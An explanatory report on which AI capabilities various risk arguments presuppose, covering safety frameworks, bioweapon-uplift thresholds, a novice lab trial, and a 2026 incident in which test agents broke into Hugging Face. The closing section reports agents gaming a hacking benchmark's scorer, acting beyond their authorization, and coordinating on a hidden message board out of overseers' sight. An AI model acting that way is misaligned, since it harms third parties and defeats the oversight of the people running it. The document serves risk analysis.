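# The capability levels that different AI risk arguments presuppose

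## What it means for a risk argument to presuppose a capability

An AI risk argument is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale or help people cause it. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to Alan Turing, who told the public in 1951 to expect intelligent machines to take control.

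Current AI risk arguments predict very different outcomes. In one, an untrained person makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help. In another, AI systems take power from governments and keep it. In the most extreme, everyone dies. The arguments also assume different AI capabilities, so a finding about today's systems may matter a great deal to one argument and hardly at all to another.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a specified kind of harm becomes possible or specified precautions are required. Ability is rarely the only factor that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, lists capability as one component of a risk threshold, along with impact, computing power, reach and other factors.

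### The four parts of a risk argument

Arguments about AI risk have at least four parts: what the system can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), what resources or channels it can act through (its affordances, such as internet access, money or a robot), and how strong the world's defences are. Similarly, whether someone reaches a mountain village by car depends on whether she can drive, whether she sets out, whether she has a car, and whether the road is open.

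*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an influential proposal for testing AI models, proposes that developers assess a model's capability to cause extreme harm separately from its propensity, or inclination, to do so. Extreme harm here means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. When a person misuses a model, it is mostly the person's inclination that matters, since the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

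*PropensityBench* (2025) measures propensity without also measuring skill. It gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) a task and both safe and harmful tools, either of which would get the task done. The harmful tools only simulate a dangerous capability, and some scenarios put the agent under pressure. Because the agent is given both kinds of tool, its choice reflects its tendencies, and choosing a harmful tool does not show that it could do the dangerous thing without one.

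The most useful vocabulary for access comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use those affordances, and from its deployment context, which is the job people give it and the surroundings in which it does that job. They advise policymakers to start with these outside factors because researchers still understand too little about how capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. In a simple example from Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an agent with read-only access to a database cannot directly alter it, however clever the agent is.

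That example holds only while the restriction stays in place. Stix and colleagues expect that a very advanced system might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more affordances or permissions. A system good at hacking might take them. Access limits what a modest system can do with its skills, but a sufficiently skilled system may be able to widen its own access, so we cannot assume that skill and access are independent when arguing about very capable systems.

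Whether a capability creates a risk also depends on society's defences. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should judge the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It considers the deployment environment, the threat source (the people or malfunctions that could set off the harm), the enabling capability, and the resilience of society. Under this framework, a release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model that could help someone design a dangerous organism might therefore cross the threshold only where DNA suppliers do not check every order.

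Tse and colleagues conclude from this that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. A well-equipped team can train the safety features out of a downloaded model and put the altered version online, where people without that skill can use it. The relevant capability is therefore what a strong team could extract from the model, which may be well above what the model shows on the day of release. Open release can also strengthen resilience, because defenders get the model as well. The framework has no formula for weighing the benefit against the risk, so assessors are expected to judge the four dimensions together.

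Sienicki and Sienicki divide the same material more finely. For a system acting on its own, they write its potential to cause consequential effects as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), where C is capability, A autonomy, X external access, P persistence over time and S strategic competence. They leave the function g unspecified and warn against multiplying such factors together. Multiplication would be wrong for AI risk because a zero for any factor would make the total zero, and a model with no autonomy can still help a murderer.

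### Necessary and sufficient capabilities

Being able to drive is necessary for reaching a village if no bus goes there (leaving aside lifts and long walks), but not if one does. It is sufficient only for someone who has a car and finds the road open. Whether a skill is necessary or sufficient thus depends on the rest of the situation. Likewise, a capability threshold holds only relative to propensity, access and defences.

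A risk argument presupposes a capability when the harm it describes could not happen, by the route it describes, without that capability. Evidence that AI systems lack the capability therefore defeats the argument for now. Evidence that they have it shows that one condition for the harm is met, but others may not be. If a capability is instead sufficient for the harm, finding it is alarming when the other conditions are met, but failing to find it proves little, because another combination of skills might cause the same harm.

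Discussions of "dangerous levels" often overlook this distinction. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. This assumes the worst about propensity, so only ability has to be assessed. The rule is a sensible way to decide how much protection a model needs, but it doesn't measure how likely the harm is.

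In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith leans towards a capability threshold that is necessary for the risk rather than sufficient. He studies "APS systems", which outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today (such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion), make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and have "strategic awareness", a term explained below. He concedes that this definition includes some systems that would not be very threatening, and doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

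A capability can also be necessary for one step of an argument but insufficient for a later one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) divides the standard argument about power-seeking AI into four stages: some systems are capable enough, they develop goals that diverge from human goals, they seek power, and this leaves humanity permanently disempowered. Capability is explicit only in the first stage, as the ability to do many important tasks at or above human level. But the last stage requires a system, or a collection of systems, that can prevail over people who resist, and the ability to do many tasks well does not obviously include that.

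The word "level" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a single skill, such as finding flaws in software, to a bundle of skills, or to general ability across nearly everything people do. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several dangerous capabilities. One model doesn't need the whole bundle, because the user, hired workers or another AI system can supply a missing skill. Carlsmith counts many smaller systems working together as one system with advanced capability.

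### A list of dangerous capabilities

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues drew up a list of nine dangerous capabilities, which they described as incomplete:

- cyber-offence;
- deception;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- political strategy;
- weapons acquisition;
- long-horizon planning;
- AI development, meaning the ability to build new AI systems or adapt existing ones;
- situational awareness;
- self-proliferation, which covers breaking out of the local computing environment, earning money, renting computers and running further AI systems on them.

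Most of these would help a system exert influence or threaten security. Situational awareness is listed instead because it would help a system with harmful aims evade human oversight.

The list has no entry for robotics or any other direct handling of matter. The closest entry is weapons acquisition, where one example is a model that could assemble a bioweapon with human assistance. Political strategy is also less demanding than it sounds. The entry describes the planning an actor needs to gain and use influence among many rivals, but one example of evidence is high scores in forecasting competitions, and skill at forecasting does not necessarily enable someone to win elections.

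TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress on dangerous capabilities, later used the list, leaving out deception. It maps the other eight capabilities onto four ways AI systems might take over, meaning that they irreversibly gain power over humanity. A takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven of the eight capabilities, and one by persuasion requires six. A takeover by AI systems that already hold powerful positions and collude requires three: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. For takeover by self-improvement, the site lists only AI development.

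A system that improves itself must still acquire whatever abilities a takeover requires, so that last entry, AI development, is not the least demanding requirement. The other capabilities are supposed to follow from it. The mapping also doesn't specify how much of each capability a scenario needs. The site cautions that some benchmark scores may not reflect the dangerous capability they represent, and that experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

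### Awareness and competence

Four abilities recur in the arguments, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI, how people train and run it, and whether they are testing it, and can use that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a strict definition with three conditions. The model must know in technical detail how developers make models like it, it must be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and this knowledge must be self-locating, meaning the model knows that it is about itself. The paper gives the example of Brad Pitt knowing some facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model without self-locating knowledge could know all about safety tests but never use that knowledge while being tested.

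Other authors require less. For Hadshar, a system need only be aware of being an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a spectrum that researchers can test through behaviour. It warns against confusing this with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense, since a model could score highly on such tests without having any experiences.

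In Carlsmith's sense, a planning system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents reasonably accurately what would result from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough test, the system should be able to say about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. It must also use that understanding when it makes plans, not just give the right answers.

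Strategic competence is the ability to win long contests against capable opponents in the open world. Sienicki and Sienicki describe its components as anticipating how others will respond, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first attempt fails. Someone may understand that controlling a port would make him rich but not know how to take it from the people who control it.

Physical competence is the ability to bring about and sustain effects in the material world, through machines or through people. Sustaining them is a large part of this ability, since most physical processes need fuel, spare parts and repair. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that cognitive ability does not automatically bring physical power, although even a system that only produces text has some influence if people act on what it writes.

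A comparison of four cases shows how far these abilities can come apart.

| | Situational awareness | Strategic awareness | Strategic competence | Physical competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | None | None; its model of the world is the board | None outside the game | None; it needs something to place the stones |
| Chatbot that recognises a test | Some | Uncertain; it may describe what power brings without planning on that basis | Not shown | None of its own; people may act on its answers |
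| Human general | High, in the human sense of knowing one's own position | High | High | High, through soldiers and equipment that others supply |
| Industrial robot | None | None | None | Strong but narrow; people power and repair it |

The Go program is the most instructive row because it shows that superhuman planning doesn't require any understanding of power. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with some moves that neither its engineers nor expert players had foreseen. Carlsmith counts it as a genuine planner because it uses a model to choose actions that achieve its objectives, but it fails his test of strategic awareness because that model covers only the board. The general has little physical strength of his own and would lose nearly all his physical competence if his soldiers stopped obeying him.

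Confusing these abilities produces errors in both directions. One error is to infer that takeover is near because a model recognises tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and then behave differently. This makes every other safety test harder to trust, since a model that detects a test could behave well only while it is being tested. But recognising tests is only one of the abilities in the table. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly treats experiments on shutdown resistance and self-replication as evidence about components of a full loss of control, not as evidence that current systems can cause one.

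The opposite error is to infer that all AI risk is remote because a model cannot run a business or move a box. If a model can do neither, that would count against arguments in which AI systems must outmanoeuvre human institutions or keep factories going by themselves. It would not count against an argument in which a human criminal makes the plan, carries it out, and lacks only knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that an error with large consequences need not involve any planning against human opposition.

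### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

The best-known labels for advanced AI don't specify a definite capability threshold. Carlsmith finds at least three meanings of "human-level AI": a single system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, a single system that can do whatever a given person can do, and a state of automation in which machines do nearly every task better and more cheaply than workers. The second meaning also depends on whether the person is average or the best in the field. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is even less precise. Some writers use it as a synonym for human-level AI, and others use it to mean a human-like ability to learn, which is different from already being able to perform the tasks.

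"Superintelligence" has a more settled definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. But this definition compares the system with people, while a risk argument needs to compare it with a task and the obstacles to that task. Vold and Harris argue that a narrow system, one that excels in only one field, might pose an existential risk if that field were critical enough, such as military decision-making, and if the system had the means to act there and aims hostile to human interests. Writers on loss of control also disagree about whether it requires superintelligence. Stix and colleagues found that some of them tie it to superintelligence and others to AI that is more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

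Because Russell's phrase includes the word "sufficiently", no counterexample can refute it, but it also gives no threshold that anyone could measure. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" has a similar weakness. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This definition describes an outcome, so anyone who grants that a system has such an advantage has already granted that it could take over, and still has to explain which abilities would let it do so. Vold and Harris use the same term for ability well above the human level in some relevant domains. A system could meet that condition in financial trading without coming anywhere near world domination.

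## Helping a novice make a biological weapon

The argument about biological weapons is more specific than labels such as "superintelligence" about which abilities would cause harm. Some people would like to kill on a large scale, but very few of them know how to make a pathogen. An AI model that supplied the missing expertise would let more of them succeed. AI companies have written capability thresholds for this case, so it is a good example of how to turn a risk argument into a testable level of ability.

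### From a threat model to a threshold

A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm would happen and who would cause it. An analyst can turn one into a capability threshold by naming the actor, finding the step that stops this actor today, identifying what help would get them past it, and setting a test for whether an AI can provide that help. Karnofsky (2024) does all four for chemical and biological weapons in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

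Karnofsky's actor has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but lacks the deep expertise needed to make a biological weapon. Karnofsky thinks someone with that expertise could plausibly make some of these weapons on a modest budget and without especially scarce materials. Few people have it, and fewer still would want to use it this way. An expert adviser would remove the obstacle by answering the novice's questions as they come up and looking at the novice's pictures and videos. The threshold is therefore AI that advises as effectively as a human expert, so that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could plausibly be catastrophic.

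In the ideal experiment, researchers would give determined amateurs basic equipment, the internet and the AI model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run this with a real weapon, but researchers can substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty. Karnofsky calls such a test a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation of a capability that anyone could run in practice. A model that did well on one might still lack the dangerous ability outside the laboratory, but there would be no practical way left to check, so he argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Failure on simpler tests, such as written questions, is reassuring if a model would have to pass them in order to pass the limit eval, but success on them proves little.

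The threshold is different for a moderately resourced state programme. Such a programme already employs trained scientists, so basic advice would add little, but it lacks the very best people and would find it hard to recruit them in secret. Karnofsky's threshold for this case is AI that lifts several such programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023. Tests for this threshold should use participants with some expertise rather than novices. As a precedent, he mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

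### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

A "tripwire" is Karnofsky's word for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly precautions. He proposes five criteria for choosing one:

- A plausible threat model connects the capability to a risk beyond those that society already faces.
- Cutting the risk to a low level could require difficult precautions.
- Without those precautions the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
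- The description of the capability is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Advice to a novice easily meets most of these criteria. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so a biological weapon could clearly do enough damage. The precautions are difficult because users keep finding ways to "jailbreak" models, that is, to talk them out of their refusals, and because a thief who copied a model's parameters could remove its safeguards. A laboratory experiment with a harmless substitute provides the limit eval. As for timing, Karnofsky mostly considers tasks that some humans can already do and assumes an AI that works through a screen, as a remote employee would, and advising a novice fits both conditions.

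The weakest point is the threat model, which assumes that a novice could make a biological weapon with advice from a remote expert. Karnofsky says only that this might be so and that others were trying to test it. If people learn laboratory skills mainly by working alongside someone in person, most novices would still fail even with a perfect remote adviser.

His example of a capability that probably fails the criteria is skill at fraud. After the first incidents, banks would spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and the losses might never become large enough to meet the criteria. A criterion in OpenAI's framework separates the two cases more directly by requiring that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

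### What the model has to supply

This argument presupposes a model with reliable expert knowledge, because a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Experiments fail for many reasons, so the model must also be able to work out what went wrong from a beginner's description or a blurred photograph. Finally, it must be able to keep helping, possibly for months, someone who doesn't know the vocabulary or what to ask.

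The only affordance the model needs is a way to give advice, because the human does the physical work. The model needs no goals of its own, since the human has already decided to do harm. It also doesn't need to know that it is an AI or whether anyone is testing it, and it doesn't need to be able to outwit a government. The one propensity that matters is whether the model refuses, but refusal here is a safeguard that the developer has added, and a skilled attacker can train it out of an open-weight model.

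A critic could reply that expertise isn't the main thing novices lack, or that other obstacles would stop them even with good advice. Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might contain the risk however capable the models are.

### The thresholds in company safety frameworks

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities would make its models dangerous and what precautions each one calls for. Anthropic based its first framework, in 2023, on "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Karnofsky reports that by December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

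The table compares the biological and chemical thresholds in three of these documents, the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds, High and Critical are OpenAI's, and the last row is Google DeepMind's. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

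| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No baseline in the definition |
| CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon, potentially as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without one of the few world-leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
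| High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle with connected equipment and no human intervention | No baseline in the definition |
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

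Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds describe nearly the same actor, and neither company means a randomly chosen member of the public. CB-1 includes deployment, while High covers only creating the threat, so a model could reach High without reaching CB-1.

CB-2 assumes a team with money and trained staff, and depends on whether the model can replace a specialist of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Under the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, no human does the physical work, so a model would need automated laboratory equipment to meet it. This is the only threshold in the table that presupposes physical competence.

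The fixed baselines in the last column, the tools of 2021 and the models of 2023, matter because they make it possible to measure cumulative uplift. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, ten small improvements could add up to a large uplift without any single model crossing the line.

Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. But its CBRN level is worded in terms of an outcome, additional expected harm, which assessors cannot determine from the model alone. They also have to work out who would attack, with what resources and against what defences. In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the process still rests on the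 company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before outside release at High, and its framework calls for halting further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections for CB-1, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. But its policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

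### Where developers have placed their models

In April 2025 OpenAI judged that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon. In July it began applying the precautions for its High capability level in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent, though it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

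Google DeepMind similarly could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, but later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) put the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the level as well. The evidence came from multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and from exercises in which experts played the attacker and tried to extract useful help. The model's answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Outside testers found that the model might save trained users time in chemistry and biology, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them.

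The two Gemini verdicts are hard to compare because Google DeepMind revised its method between them, putting more weight on expected harm in the real world and less on capability in isolation. Deep Think reached the company's early-warning threshold and Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored notably higher on a benchmark about assembling DNA. The revised method may well be better, but Gemini 3 Pro's clearance under it is not evidence that the model is less capable than Deep Think.

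Anthropic has placed its strongest 2026 models higher. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

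The verdict on Mythos 5 depends on the wording of the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic (2026) revised in May, a few weeks before it assessed the model, to track the threat of concern more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier wording as focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and notes that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. But helping a capable team significantly is easier than replacing a world-leading specialist, so a model could do the first and not the second. The June assessment of Mythos 5 reads much like a description of such a model.

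Treating a model as having a capability is also weaker than showing that it has it. A company that cannot rule out a capability may sensibly apply the precautions anyway, but the label then reflects the company's uncertainty as much as the model's abilities. Most of the tests behind these labels are also indirect. None of those listed in an earlier Anthropic system card has a beginner work in a laboratory for two months. The card lists long virology problems, questions that include images, an uplift trial, and attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, some of them carried out with CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models.

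### A randomised trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half of the participants studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

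Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Three of the tasks formed a core series, and the main measure of success was completing all three.

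Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them, since the AI group would have had the higher rate if two more of its members had finished.

The results for single tasks were a little better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

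Because so few people finished, the study also pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the data had been seen. The model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). That range includes a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely. The effect on a chain of tasks can't be found by multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task. For the core sequence as a whole, the same model gave a ratio of only 1.32, again with a wide interval.

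The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group actually achieved, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success; it had only about a 36% chance of doing so. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with AI help that would worry a biosecurity official, though it is evidence against the more alarming forecasts that AI would more than double the success rate.

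### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

The models in the trial were among the best available on biology benchmarks, and leading models had outperformed experts on some of them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overstate the models' usefulness because experts write the questions. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know the right terms, ask precise questions, or notice when an answer is wrong. A model can therefore answer a virologist's questions very well but be of little use to a novice who wouldn't think to ask them.

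Beginners' lack of manual skill may also have contributed to the gap between benchmark and laboratory, but it doesn't explain the pattern across the tasks very well. Both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some things are easier to copy from a video than from text. But growing cells depends heavily on technique, and more than half of the participants succeeded at it even without AI. The models failed more clearly in the DNA assembly task, where much of the work is choosing the right sequences and materials, and where they often gave wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. At least some of the gap therefore came from what the models didn't know, or from what beginners couldn't get out of them.

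Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why something looks wrong. Yet people who used the models more, or who uploaded more images, were not detectably better at growing cells. How well people asked may matter more than how much they asked, but the trial can't show that.

A laboratory trial also has limits. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and they let participants do the tasks separately instead of as steps in one project. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make all the steps work together, and might fail at a step the trial left out. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks and be more motivated than a student paid by the hour. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

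The trial is an even poorer guide to later models. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, became available only about two weeks before the end. The models were weakest at DNA assembly, where Google DeepMind has since reported notable progress by Gemini 3 Pro on a written benchmark, though we can't tell from a written benchmark whether that progress would help a beginner in the lab. Users are changing too, and people who work with AI every day will probably get more out of it than most of the participants did in 2025.

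The trial found that models with good benchmark scores did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025, so good scores alone do not prove that 2026 models do. This does not contradict Anthropic's decision to treat its newer models as CB-1, because those models are different and the decision is precautionary.

### When a small uplift matters

Suppose the true uplift is about 1.4 times. Whether that is a lot depends on what it multiplies:

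expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × size of harm

Sienicki and Sienicki's warning against multiplying risk factors doesn't apply here, because there would be no harm if nobody made an attempt or if attempts had no chance of success. The numbers in the following table are invented, and only the comparisons between rows matter.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
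|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| AI raises the chance 1.4 times | 10 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 |
| AI also doubles the attempts | 20 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,800 |
| AI raises the chance 1.4 times, smaller weapon | 10 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.014 |
| AI raises the chance 1.4 times, DNA screening halves it | 10 | 0.7 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 700 |

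Even in the worst row, nobody would die in most years, but the expected figure is high because a single success would kill so many people. For the same reason, an uplift of 1.4 adds 400 expected deaths a year when each success kills a million people, but practically none when each kills ten. Even a much larger uplift would be harmless if the chance of success started close to zero and stayed there, for example because nobody could get the materials.

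A trial with paid volunteers can't measure how many people would attempt to make a weapon. Someone who gives up today at the first incomprehensible protocol might carry on if a model explained it. The trial offers faint evidence of this, since more people in the AI group started the tasks. In the invented example, doubling the number of attempts adds more expected deaths than the improvement in skill does.

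The same arithmetic shows why vague thresholds are a practical problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the High threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100%. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, a 0.01% success rate would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a 100% rate would mean ten million.

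## AI agents that act without authorization

Arguments about loss of control start with AI agents doing something that nobody asked for or allowed, whereas in the argument about biological weapons, a person decides to do harm and an AI model only gives advice. The loss-of-control arguments depend on how capable the agents must be before people can no longer stop them.

Until July 2026, evidence of agents acting without authorization came mostly from laboratory tests and minor accidents. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unusually detailed investigations followed, so we can compare the abilities behind this real but limited harm with those that agents would need to escape human control.

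### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent software with a specified flaw and requires it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

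The main outside account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI models, and its team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed that a service for installing software also let them leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

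On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents discovered previously unknown flaws in the company's systems and began running their own commands there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20, after an alarm about a separate intrusion in which agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

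Agents in training had already left notes for one another on a message board and reached the internet in May, and an internal team had noticed some of this. But the leaders who responded to a related outage in July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. They closed one route, rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and then restarted the tests. Agents had a new board running by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The break-in therefore shows what the agents could do against defences with known gaps, and they might have achieved much less against better ones.

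### What the agents were after

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead looking for information about an automated scorer they expected to check their answers, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and reject any answer that hadn't come from the specified flaw.

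The evidence comes from a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read their written reasoning and labelled every motive it found: an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, and in helping other agents in 21. When it picked a single main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something useful.

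OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their flags. The agents would have received full marks for submitting the flags they had already computed, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. The agents could reason at length about how the test worked and still be wrong about it.

The transcripts that METR read suggest that the agents understood they were doing something unauthorized. Agents often wrote that the attack fell outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using credentials it had no right to. Earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents may not have considered what they did cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the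 agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

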